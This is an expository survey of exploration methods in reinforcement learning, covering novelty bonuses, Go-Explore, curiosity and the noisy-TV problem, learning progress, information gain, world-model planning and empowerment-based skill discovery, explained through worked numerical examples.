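Go-Explore had a large effect on the field because of its results on Atari games, then a standard test. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must cross many trap-filled rooms to find a few rewards, it averaged 43,791 points. The previous best under the same rules was 11,618, and the human average was 4,753. Go-Explore beat the average human score in all eleven games that Ecoffet and colleagues selected as hard or unsolved. The program Agent57 passed human level across the Atari games at about the same time, but under easier conditions.

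The agent succeeded partly because it could return to a cell by loading a saved state of the game. It only later trained a policy that could cope with chance events. A physical robot can't load a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that returns to cells using a goal-conditioned policy. With cells based on the agent's position, this version still beat human scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, another hard game.

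An experiment with a simulated robot arm is a better test of what returning adds. The arm had to put an object on one of four shelves and earned a reward only for success. Go-Explore found a way to do this for every shelf within 20 million frames. A second agent, given a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus computed from the same cells, never earned the reward in 2 billion frames of training. Both agents measured novelty in the same way, so the measure doesn't explain the difference. The second agent never learned to grasp reliably, so it couldn't return to the states from which there was more to find. Go-Explore did have an advantage, because it could again load saved states.

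Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *First Go, then Post-Explore*, tested the other half of the idea, exploration after arrival, by switching it on and off within one algorithm. With it on, agents reached more of the possible goals in five environments. Their formula for choosing goals can favour rare states, but they set that preference to zero in four of the environments and close to zero in the fifth. The gain therefore came from exploring after reaching a goal, and it provides little evidence about whether the goal should be rare.

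An agent with a world model can also plan a route to rare states before it moves. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) describes each state as a list of objects and their conditions, such as a potion in the agent's inventory. The agent plans several steps ahead in its model toward combinations it has rarely tried, with a count bonus as its only reward. Later it can use the same model to plan toward any state it has discovered. Counting works because the descriptions recur even when the images don't, but in the main experiments the agent was given the descriptions ready-made.

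### When the bonus fades

A novelty bonus is supposed to fade so that a task reward can take over, but it can fade too soon. Suppose the agent looks into one end of a corridor and leaves to explore elsewhere. By the time it comes back, the rooms on the way have become familiar, so no bonus leads it to the unexplored far end. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment, and Go-Explore avoids it by keeping every discovered cell in the archive.

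Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, answer the problem with a reward that partly renews itself. Their agent keeps a memory of the states it has visited in the current episode, which is one run from a starting point to a reset, and empties the memory when the next episode begins. The reward for a state is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is a count estimated from its nearest neighbours in this memory. A near-identical neighbour adds about 1 to $n$, and one at a typical distance adds about 0.001. Random network distillation supplies a second factor, $\alpha$, which is high for states that are new over the agent's lifetime. The full reward is

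$$r=r_{\text{episode}}\cdot\min\{\max\{\alpha,1\},5\}.$$

If the reward within the episode is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 3, the agent gets a reward of 1.5. Once the state is familiar and $\alpha$ has fallen below 1, the agent still gets 0.5 for its first visits in each new episode. So it keeps passing through known rooms and can find what lies beyond them.

This has a drawback, since the agent keeps earning rewards in every episode for visiting a hallway it has already fully explored. To keep these rewards from interfering with a task, the agent learns a family of behaviours that give the intrinsic reward different weights, including zero, and it can use the zero-weight behaviour when someone sets a task. That solves the problem for an agent with a task reward, but an agent without one still revisits the same places in every episode.

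### Rare states that are out of reach

A state can be rare because it is hard to reach, so an agent that seeks it may fail repeatedly and learn nothing. Choosing only among states the agent has already reached rules out impossible images as goals, but the agent may be unable to reach a state again if it first got there by luck. In one of Pitis and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm stacked blocks on a table without edges. After about 5 million steps, the agent's performance began to deteriorate because it had started to pursue goals off the table. Pitis and colleagues note that an agent free to choose its own goals may also choose unsafe ones.

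The usual reply is to add a better filter, such as MEGA's check on which goals the agent is likely to achieve or the reachability estimate of Zhao and colleagues. A filter helps, but reaching a rare state can still be a waste. In *Planning Goals for Exploration*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023) point out that a rare state may be a dead end. They found that agents explored less well with goals at the frontier than with goals chosen for the exploration expected after reaching them. The journey also uses up time. *TopoExplore* (2026) adds a score based on the shape of the explored region to Go-Explore's counts. It considers an agent on a grid that must restart every $T$ steps. If getting back to a cell takes $\ell$ steps, only $T-\ell$ remain for exploring, so when $T=100$, a cell 90 steps away leaves 10.

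### New but useless

The closet has the highest bonus in the building, yet the agent can do little there. A defender of this view can reply that an agent without a task can't know that the closet is useless, and that it can find out quickly, since 12 more visits bring the closet's bonus down to the workshop's. This is a good reply if the building has one closet, but with a thousand closets the same policy takes 12,000 visits, and real environments contain far more rare and pointless states than useful ones. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once their agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, probably because states so close to death were rare in its experience.

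Designers can reduce the waste by deciding which differences make a state new. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells in *Montezuma's Revenge* by room, position, level and the keys the agent held, instead of by shrunken images, the average score rose from 43,791 to about 1.7 million. Pitis and colleagues suspect that MEGA works largely because its goals describe things that matter for the tasks, such as the positions of blocks. In both cases, people supplied much of the knowledge of what is worth reaching, and the agent seeks rare states within the limits they set.

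Counts also don't measure how much the agent learns from a visit. After 16 visits each, the closet and the workshop have the same bonus of 0.25, even though the world model's error has been falling quickly in the workshop and was small from the start in the closet.

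## The view that the agent should seek what it can learn from

A curious agent would choose between the closet and the workshop by how much exploring each could still improve its world model. The argument for this is that a good model helps with any later task. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions can use the same model to fetch a tool, lock a door or meet a visitor, whereas a policy learned for one errand may be useless for the next. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, where the aim is to collect the data that most improve the agent's model.

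An agent can't know in advance how much it will learn from visiting a state, so it needs an estimate. The obvious one is its error in predicting what happens there, but where outcomes are random, that error stays high even after the agent has learned all it can. Much of the research on curiosity has tried to fix this.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own model's mistakes. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

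$$r_t=\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert,$$

the distance between the next state the model predicted and the one that followed. A large error means that the model has something wrong. The agent goes there, the model trains on what the agent finds, the error falls, and the agent moves on.

An agent that seeks high prediction error goes to the room in the building where a screen shows static, because its world model's error is highest there. No model can predict static, so the error stays at 0.9 and the agent never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

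Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to filter out noise, such as static on a screen, before measuring prediction error. They train an encoder together with a network that predicts, from the encodings of two consecutive observations, which action the agent took between them. The encoder learns to keep whatever helps with this prediction, such as the agent's position, and can drop the static. A second network predicts the next encoding from the current one and the action, and its error is the reward.

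In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this kind of reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. With Pathak and colleagues' encoder, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, though they never received the score as a reward. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a long run of hits leaves a complicated, hard-to-predict pattern of bricks. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works in these games because designers arrange them to lead a player onward. If so, the result is weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed for a player. In a few games, including *Atlantis*, curious agents did worse than random ones.

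The module is also vulnerable to randomness that the agent can trigger itself. Suppose the agent holds a remote control that puts a random picture on a screen when pressed. A new picture is then the best clue that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to keep information about the screen. When Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually recovered.

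Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much random observations reduce a curious agent's exploration, using a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. With the curiosity module, it visited 91% of them. They then added an action that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation, and coverage fell to 13%.

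### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber proposed a repair in the same year, which was to reward the fall in error instead of the error. If $e(\theta_t)$ is the model's error on a transition before it trains on that transition and $e(\theta_{t+1})$ the error afterwards, the reward is

$$r_t=e(\theta_t)-e(\theta_{t+1}).$$

Learning progress is the amount by which the agent's error has fallen between an earlier measurement and the present one. In the building, the error fell by 0.3 in the workshop and 0.1 in the closet, and did not change in the hallway, in the room with the screen or at the control desk. The agent therefore goes to the workshop, and leaves when the error there stops falling. Other agents measure progress in reaching goals, which can favour different places.

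The fall in error is hard to measure. One training step changes the error only slightly, so chance can easily hide the change. A model that has just trained on one frame of static will also predict that frame a little better, which looks like progress. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate how large the previous model's error would have been on average, and subtract the current model's error from that estimate to get the reward. They prove that, under a simple model of noise, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

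They also take the logarithm of the error, which changes the comparison between rooms. If the errors in the table are mean squared errors, the closet's fall from 0.3 to 0.2 gives a reward of $\log_2(0.3/0.2)=0.58$ bits, and the workshop's fall from 0.8 to 0.5 gives $\log_2(0.8/0.5)=0.68$ bits. The workshop's reward is now only slightly larger than the closet's, instead of three times as large. The idea of learning progress doesn't determine which scale is right.

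Hou and colleagues tested their method in a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit. The agent saw only camera images, and one wall showed random pixels. It reached 1,434 places on average, more than with any rival method. In the same maze without noise, a method that rewards novelty did slightly better than theirs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

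Bhaskara and Wang have a different complaint about learning progress. It counts only the latest transition, but training on the workshop can make the model worse at predicting the hallway. They start instead from the total fall in error over everything the agent has ever experienced. Computing that at every step would be far too slow, but if early and late improvements count equally, the sum simplifies. Take one visit to the workshop. The model's error on that visit changes with each later update, and adding up all the changes cancels every value in between. What remains is the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training:

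$$r_t=e(\theta_t)-e(\theta_\infty).$$

The second term is the noise floor, the error that further training will not remove. A network called the critic estimates it by learning to predict the size of the error on each transition after an update. Bhaskara and Wang expect this to be easier than learning the world, since the critic only has to learn that static is hard to predict. Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases, the first with the floor set to zero and the second with the floor set to the error after one update.

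If the floor is 0.9 in the room with the screen and 0.1 everywhere else, the three measures compare as follows:

| Room | Prediction error | Fall in error | Error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closet | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Room with a screen | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Control desk | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In a small grid world with some unpredictable squares, the critic's reward led to a more accurate model in less time than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation did. But the critic trains on the errors of a model that is still learning. Where learning is slow, those errors stay high for a long time, and the critic could misclassify something learnable as noise.

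### Information gain and disagreement

Information gain separates ignorance from randomness more directly. Let $w$ stand for the unknown rules of the environment and $h$ for the next observation. The expected information gain of an action is the mutual information between them,

$$I(h;w)=H(h)-H(h\mid w),$$

which is the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rules.

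Suppose a switch in the workshop either always lights a lamp or never does, and the agent thinks both equally likely. Its uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit. It would have no uncertainty if it knew how the switch was wired, so it gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit by pressing the switch. A single point on the static screen is black or white at random, which is also 1 bit of uncertainty, but the agent would be just as uncertain if it knew how the screen works. It therefore gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits by watching that point. Elmoznino and colleagues use the same equation to explain the noisy-TV problem. An agent's expected surprise equals its information gain plus the randomness of the environment, so an agent that seeks surprise seeks randomness as well as information.

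To calculate the gain exactly, an agent would need a probability for every possible set of rules, which is rarely feasible. A common approximation trains several models on the same experience, an ensemble, and measures how much their predictions differ:

$$D=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average. If five models predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 for some feature of the workshop, their disagreement is 0.18/4 = 0.045. After enough static, all five predict the same average grey for every point on the screen. They are wrong nearly every time, but their disagreement is zero, so the agent has no reason to keep watching.

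The models have to see a good deal of static before they agree, and until then it still attracts the agent. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed another approach, in which the network estimates how noisy each outcome is and the reward subtracts that estimate. Hou and colleagues' test with the car shows how the methods compare:

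| Method | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, with the noisy control |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity module | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but without noise it explored less than the ensemble. Its 6-point lead in the noisy version is small, given that its results varied by about 15 points across only five runs. Hou and colleagues were also testing their own method. The table is good evidence against the curiosity module in noisy places, but weak evidence for choosing between the last two methods.

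### Plan2Explore

Most of these rewards arrive after the visit. The agent finds something surprising, receives a reward and learns to go back, by which time the surprise has worn off. Plan2Explore, the agent that Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) present in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, uses its world model to look for places it expects to be informative before it has been there. It explores in a loop:

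1. Collect a few episodes of random behaviour.
2. Train the world model on all the experience so far.
3. Train five small networks to predict the features of the next image from the current latent state and an action.
4. Let the world model imagine many sequences of actions, and reward each imagined step by how much the five networks disagree about it. Train an exploration policy on these rewards.
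5. Run the policy in the real environment, add the results to the stored experience and return to step 2.

The ensemble can score an imagined state because disagreement, unlike prediction error, can be computed without observing the real next state. Since the policy is trained on imagined trajectories, it can learn to head for an uncertain state many steps away.

When someone sets a task, they supply a reward function. The agent applies it to its stored experience, learns to predict the reward, and trains a new policy inside the world model. It can then attempt the task without having practised it, which researchers call zero-shot control, or practise it for a few episodes first.

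Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks in which a simulated body has to balance, walk, run or flip using only camera images. They compared it with Dreamer, an agent that also learns inside a world model but receives the task reward throughout. In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore came close to Dreamer's overall performance and did better at making a one-legged robot hop. In a second test, it explored for 1,000 episodes, practised each task for 100 to 150 more, and was then competitive with Dreamer on every task. A version that could look only one step beyond its recorded experience did worse, which supports the argument for planning ahead.

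One of their experiments bears on the claim that knowledge serves any later task. They trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used the experience it had collected to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as poorly as policies trained on randomly collected experience. The model had learned little about movements that running forward didn't require. The experience Plan2Explore collected was good enough for all four tasks.

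### Adding uncertainty to a plan

Later methods use curiosity while the agent is pursuing a task. Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Enter the Void*, add a planner to Dreamer. The planner simulates 256 sequences of about 15 steps and scores each by its predicted reward plus the entropy of its predicted latent states. The agent starts on the highest-scoring sequence, and a small additional network determines at every step whether to continue or plan again. The agent follows each plan for two or three steps on average.

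In the hardest mazes, where only one path led to the agent's three goals, episodes were 20% shorter with the planner than with Dreamer alone. In *Crafter*, a survival game, the planner raised the average return by about 20%. It also helped on three of six control tasks. Replanning at every step made the agent keep changing course, and it did worse in the mazes and *Crafter*.

Entropy measures all uncertainty, including randomness, so this planner could in principle head for the static. Sundar and colleagues acknowledge this and rely partly on the predicted reward to draw the agent away. They also point out the opposite error, in which the model can be confident but wrong about a rare action whose outcome the agent has never seen, so the planner has no reason to try it.

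*EpicWorldModel* deals with a robot that has an image of its goal but can't see the goal from where it stands. An ordinary world model predicts one future. Asked to find a fridge, it may predict the fridge where kitchens in its training data usually had one. This model instead generates several futures for the same actions, each from different random numbers. The planner then looks for the actions with the lowest value of

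$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat z^{(i)}-z_g\rVert^2-\beta\,U,$$

where $\hat z^{(i)}$ is the end of the $i$-th predicted future, $z_g$ is the goal, and $U$ is the variance among the futures. The weight $\beta$ sets how much extra distance the planner will accept for the chance to look somewhere uncertain. With $\beta=0.4$, a plan with a distance of 1.0 and a variance of 0.1 scores 0.96. One with a distance of 1.2 and a variance of 0.9 scores 0.84, so the planner prefers it.

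In a maze with a limited view, the new model succeeded 86% of the time, against 64.5% for the LeWorldModel of Maes and colleagues. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract refers to this difference, in percentage points. The gain was larger in a simulated kitchen, where LeWorldModel reached its goal in 45% of episodes and the new model in 80%. Most of that gain came from predicting several futures rather than from the bonus for uncertainty, since the new model reached its goal in 72% of episodes without the bonus.

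The bonus helped most when less than half of the goal was visible at the start, raising success from one episode in six to five in six. When the goal was in plain view, success fell slightly, from 21 of 22 episodes to 19. Six episodes are very few, but the pattern is consistent with the bonus helping the robot search. However, the planner treats all variance as learnable, so a television in the kitchen might distract it.

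### Active inference

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain the behaviour of living things, puts preference and curiosity into one formula. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy, which Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, set out in a form equivalent to

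$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}[\log p(o\mid C)]-I_{\text{state}}-I_{\text{rules}}.$$

The first term favours observations $o$ that the agent prefers, where $C$ stands for its preferences. The other two are information gains, about the present state (whether the visitor has arrived) and about how the world works (what the switch does). The formula doesn't determine $C$. Evolution may supply it for an animal, but somebody has to write it for a machine. An agent with no preferences could minimise surprise by sitting in a dark room. Friston and colleagues reply that organisms come with preferences suited to their kind. Furutanpey and Dustdar removed the preferences, kept the information gain about how the world works and added a penalty for randomness. Their ensemble's disagreement shrank almost to nothing, so in practice a visit count supplied the information term. In a small maze, the agent reached the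 exit in 79% of episodes during its best stretch of training and in 4% at the end, when there was little left to learn. An agent rewarded for reaching the exit kept going there in 14 of 15 runs.

### Curiosity in language models

Large language models can learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether this could make it possible to measure learning progress with little computation. Their method compares how well such a model predicts later observations with and without one earlier observation in its input. If the predictions are worse without that observation, the model learned something from it.

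In most environments, the model may have learned something trivial from an observation that helps it predict the next one. A picture of the workshop helps to predict that the next picture will show the workshop, even if it reveals nothing about how the workshop works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can equal information gain in every environment where one state leads to the next. They also prove that their measure approaches information gain over long sequences if each trial is independent of the one before, as in separate laboratory experiments.

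One of their tests used *Mastermind*, a game of guessing a hidden sequence of colours. Agents rewarded for surprise did nearly as well as agents trained on the task itself. The experimenters then chose one colour in each game and scrambled the feedback on any guess that used it. With this change, the agents rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while agents rewarded for learning progress still did well.

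Language models now run experiments and write code as agents, and their developers often describe them as curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, object to this description in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026). They argue that an agent is only sampling if it proposes many varied hypotheses about a new material and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment, run the one from which it expected to learn most, and revise its predictions. They also require the agent to retain what it learns after the text is gone from its input, and to choose for itself what to predict in open-ended work.

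They find that some systems meet part of this standard. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and directs its search toward experiments that change the belief. WorldLLM keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. In its experiments, raw prediction error worked better than learning progress, which was hard to estimate, so the older measure can still be the better choice where there is little noise.

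It seems right to require that a curious agent choose its experiments for what it can learn from them, because otherwise any varied behaviour would count as curiosity. Lasting memory is harder to defend as a requirement, since a person who forgets everything overnight can still be curious during the day, though they will get less out of it.

### Learnable but not worth knowing

Suppose the screen stops showing static and instead displays a long list of invented telephone numbers, in the same order every day. A model can learn the list, so its error falls a little with each viewing, and learning progress and information gain would both reward the agent for watching again. Nothing it learned would help with any task in the building. Plan2Explore's tests barely address this problem, because each environment contained little besides one simulated body, and nearly everything the agent could learn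 was about how to move it. Amayuelas and colleagues list the choice of what to predict among the open problems.

A defender can answer that an agent without a task cannot know which facts will matter, and that the cheetah shows what happens when those facts are chosen for one task. The agent also loses interest in the list once it has learned it. This is a reasonable answer for one list, but the world contains far more learnable detail than any agent has time or memory for. *Plan2Explore* (2020), by Rybkin, Hafner, Pathak and colleagues, suggests using a little human guidance to steer exploration toward the relevant parts of an environment. That would probably help, but a person would again be deciding what is worth knowing, and curiosity would only affect the order in which the agent learns it.

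Curiosity also gives the agent no reason to return to what it already understands. A curious agent stays away from the control desk because the world model's error there is low and has stopped falling, even though the agent could use the desk to set the building's lights and doors in 16 different ways.

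## The view that the agent should seek states that give it control

Suppose someone is about to ask the agent in the building for something but hasn't said what. The request might be to light the workshop, lock the closet or let a visitor in. The agent can do any of these immediately from the control desk, but from the closet it would have to walk elsewhere first. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) argues for preferring places like the desk. Whatever goal an agent is later given or sets itself, it will probably do better from a state with many reliable options.

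Klyubin and colleagues argue that sugar, status and money are useful because they provide options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to move to, high status gives a chimpanzee more mates to choose from, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello judge positions partly by the number of moves open to them. Evolution could favour a general drive to seek options, because natural selection gives too little feedback to shape a separate drive for every situation. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They don't decide this by imagining their whole lives with and without it.

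### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin and colleagues call their measure of control empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a message by choosing an action and reads the message back through its sensors. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, so the empowerment of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big],$$

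where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $p(a)$ is the probability of picking each action. The term $H(S'\mid s)$ measures the variety of outcomes, and $H(S'\mid A,s)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome remains once one knows the action. A state scores high if the outcomes vary and the agent's choice determines which one it gets.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce. The hallway scores 2 bits, the closet 1, the room with the screen 1, the workshop 3 and the control desk 4, so the agent goes to the desk.

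On a slippery floor where any move the agent chooses is equally likely to land it on each of five neighbouring squares, the next square has an entropy of 2.32 bits but the agent's empowerment is zero. Most real actions give the agent partial control. If each of two buttons produces its own outcome nine times in ten and the other button's outcome once in ten, the agent has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of empowerment.

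The agent must also be able to sense what it changes. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated grid with a box in the middle. When the agent could push the box but not see it, every square had the same empowerment, as if there were no box. When it could also see the box, empowerment rose nearby, because two routes to the same square could leave the box in different places. A box the agent couldn't push lowered the empowerment around it by blocking the way.

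The probabilities $p(a)$ serve only to score the state, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that they don't predict what the agent will do there. The agent gets 4 bits for standing at the desk, whether or not it touches a switch. A policy therefore can't increase a state's empowerment, as Belikov notes, but it can take the agent to states that have more. A designer can train such a policy by using the empowerment of each state the agent visits as its reward.

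### Looking further ahead

A single action often changes very little, so researchers usually measure the empowerment of a sequence of $n$ actions by its final result. Salge and colleagues use the example of a 10-by-10 maze in which the agent can move in four directions or wait. There are $5^5=3{,}125$ sequences of five actions, many of which end in the same place. The agent can end up in only 11 squares from the worst starting squares, which score 3.46 bits, and in 46 from the best, which score 5.52 bits. High-scoring squares also tend to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, so looking five steps ahead can reveal something about the whole layout. Nobody knows how generally this holds, and an agent can't take account of anything beyond its horizon.

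A very long horizon causes a different problem, because every state can get the same score. Suppose the agent in the building has just enough time to walk to any one room and bring about one outcome there. It can choose among 4 + 2 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 32 outcomes wherever it starts, so every room scores 5 bits and the agent has no reason to leave the closet. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because every state looks the same to an all-powerful agent.

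Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, add up the empowerment $\mathcal{E}_n$ for many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{n\ge 1}\lambda^{n-1}\mathcal{E}_n(s).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and two horizons (one action and the long walk), the desk scores 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 and the closet scores 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent again prefers the desk. In small grid worlds, agents that had first learned to seek high values of this sum learned later tasks faster.

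These calculations are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Closed-loop empowerment lets it react to what it observes as it acts. For example, an agent might have time for two presses of a lamp switch that sticks half the time. If the agent must decide beforehand, it can leave the lamp as it is with certainty but can change it only half the time, which gives 0.32 bits. If it can look after the first press and press again only when the switch has stuck, it can change the lamp 75% of the time, which gives 0.56 bits. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings, but closed-loop empowerment better suits an agent that observes its surroundings at every step.

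An agent may also be unable to use all the control a state offers. Potential empowerment is the most control that any set of behaviours could achieve from a state, and effective empowerment is what a particular set achieves. An agent that has learned only two of the desk's 16 settings has an effective empowerment of 1 bit where the potential empowerment is 4 bits. *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control an environment allows from the control an agent believes it has, which depends on its model of what its actions do. An agent that has never touched the desk might think the switches do nothing and walk past. It therefore needs to learn about its world before it can seek control sensibly.

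### Estimating empowerment without listing every outcome

The standard way to calculate empowerment exactly is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, raises the probability of sequences whose results differ most from the average, and repeats until the answer stops changing. This requires the probability of every result of every sequence. Five actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion sequences, and if the results are camera images, there are too many possible images for any computer to list.

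Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a guessing game. The agent picks an action sequence and carries it out. A neural network called the decoder, $q$, then looks at the first and last states and guesses which sequence the agent used. The accuracy of its guesses gives a lower bound on the information the actions carry:

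$$I(A;S'\mid s)\ \ge\ H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s',s)\big].$$

If the agent picks among the desk's 16 settings with equal probability, the first term is 4 bits. A decoder that always gives the correct setting a probability of 1 adds $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the bound is 4 bits. If the decoder always gives the correct setting a probability of one half, it adds −1, so the bound is 3 bits. With enough samples, a poor decoder makes the estimate too low but never too high. Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the decoder and training the choice of sequences, using only the agent's experience. In worlds small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, their agents behaved as they would have if they had used the exact values.

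For physical systems, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) approximates empowerment another way, treating actions as small pushes whose effects add up and assuming some noise in the sensors. The capacity of such a channel is quick to compute. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimate in a planner. The planner samples action sequences as usual but scores them by how much control they give the agent, so it needs no target image. A simulated one-legged robot dropped on the ground got up and settled into a crouch, although nobody had specified a posture. The crouch offered more control than standing straight. An older empowerment controller, which measured control with one set of actions and moved with another, couldn't keep the robot stable.

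### Skill discovery

An agent can also avoid listing action sequences by learning a limited number of behaviours that have different results. Researchers call these behaviours skills. Each is the same policy with a different extra input, $z$, which stays fixed while the agent uses the skill. A well-known method for learning them is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train as follows:

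1. Draw a skill $z$ at random, with every skill equally likely.
2. Follow that skill for an episode.
3. Train a network, the discriminator, to guess the skill from each state the agent visits.
4. Pay the agent $\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$, where $q$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and $p$ is the probability of drawing it.

With 16 skills and base-2 logarithms, the agent's reward is 0 bits when the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1/16 (chance), 3 bits at 1/2 and 4 bits at 1. The agent also gets a small reward for acting randomly, which pushes the skills apart because a skill that wanders is recognisable only if it stays away from the others. Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the method as maximising the empowerment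 of an agent whose actions are its skills.

The discriminator can tell skills apart even when they hardly differ. Leaning slightly left or right gives the same 1 bit as walking to opposite ends of the building. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) objects that mutual information can therefore rank two sets of skills equally when one explores much better. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, point out that agents trained this way often learn simple, nearly static behaviours. They replace the reward with

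$$r=\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z,\qquad \lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert\le 1 \text{ for neighbouring states}.$$

Here $\phi$ places each state on a learned map, and the skill $z$ is a direction on that map. The agent earns reward by moving in that direction. One action can move it at most one unit on the map, so two states can be far apart only if getting from one to the other takes many steps. An agent that spends one step leaning left earns at most 1 in total, while one that walks 50 steps away can earn up to 50. With this reward, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid learned from camera images to move in varied ways, which no earlier skill-discovery method had achieved.

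Park and colleagues concluded that skill learning should give up mutual information, but Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues disagree in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024). They show that METRA's training enforces the limit on distance only on average, and that it closely approximates a method based on mutual information, in which a network picks out the true skill from a set of random ones. They attribute METRA's better exploration to an extra term in the policy's objective. Their own method, contrastive successor features, learns the map by picking out the true skill, then trains the policy by predicting which parts of the map the agent will pass through. It has fewer components than METRA and did about as well on six simulated control tasks.

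Learning skills is still different from seeking empowerment. Training usually starts every episode in about the same place and rewards the agent for behaving in different ways. The skills may carry it elsewhere. When Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway, it learned skills that took it into the large room beyond, where they had more space to differ. But the training doesn't move the agent to a good starting point before it picks a skill. To seek empowerment, the agent in the closet has to go to the control desk first and then choose what to do.

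### Scaling Empowered Agents

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supplies this missing step with a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). The skills an agent can carry out from a state give a lower bound on that state's empowerment, and SEE relies on this bound. It jointly trains a positioning policy, which takes the agent to a promising state, and a skill policy, which acts from there.

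1. Run the positioning policy for 100 steps.
2. Draw a random skill and follow it for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot environments and up to 900 in the survival game *Crafter*.
3. Train a classifier to recognise the skill from the state where it began and a state some time later.
4. Reward the skill policy when the classifier recognises its skill.
5. Estimate the empowerment of a state by averaging the reward the agent can expect from eight random skills started there.
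6. Pay the positioning policy this estimate.

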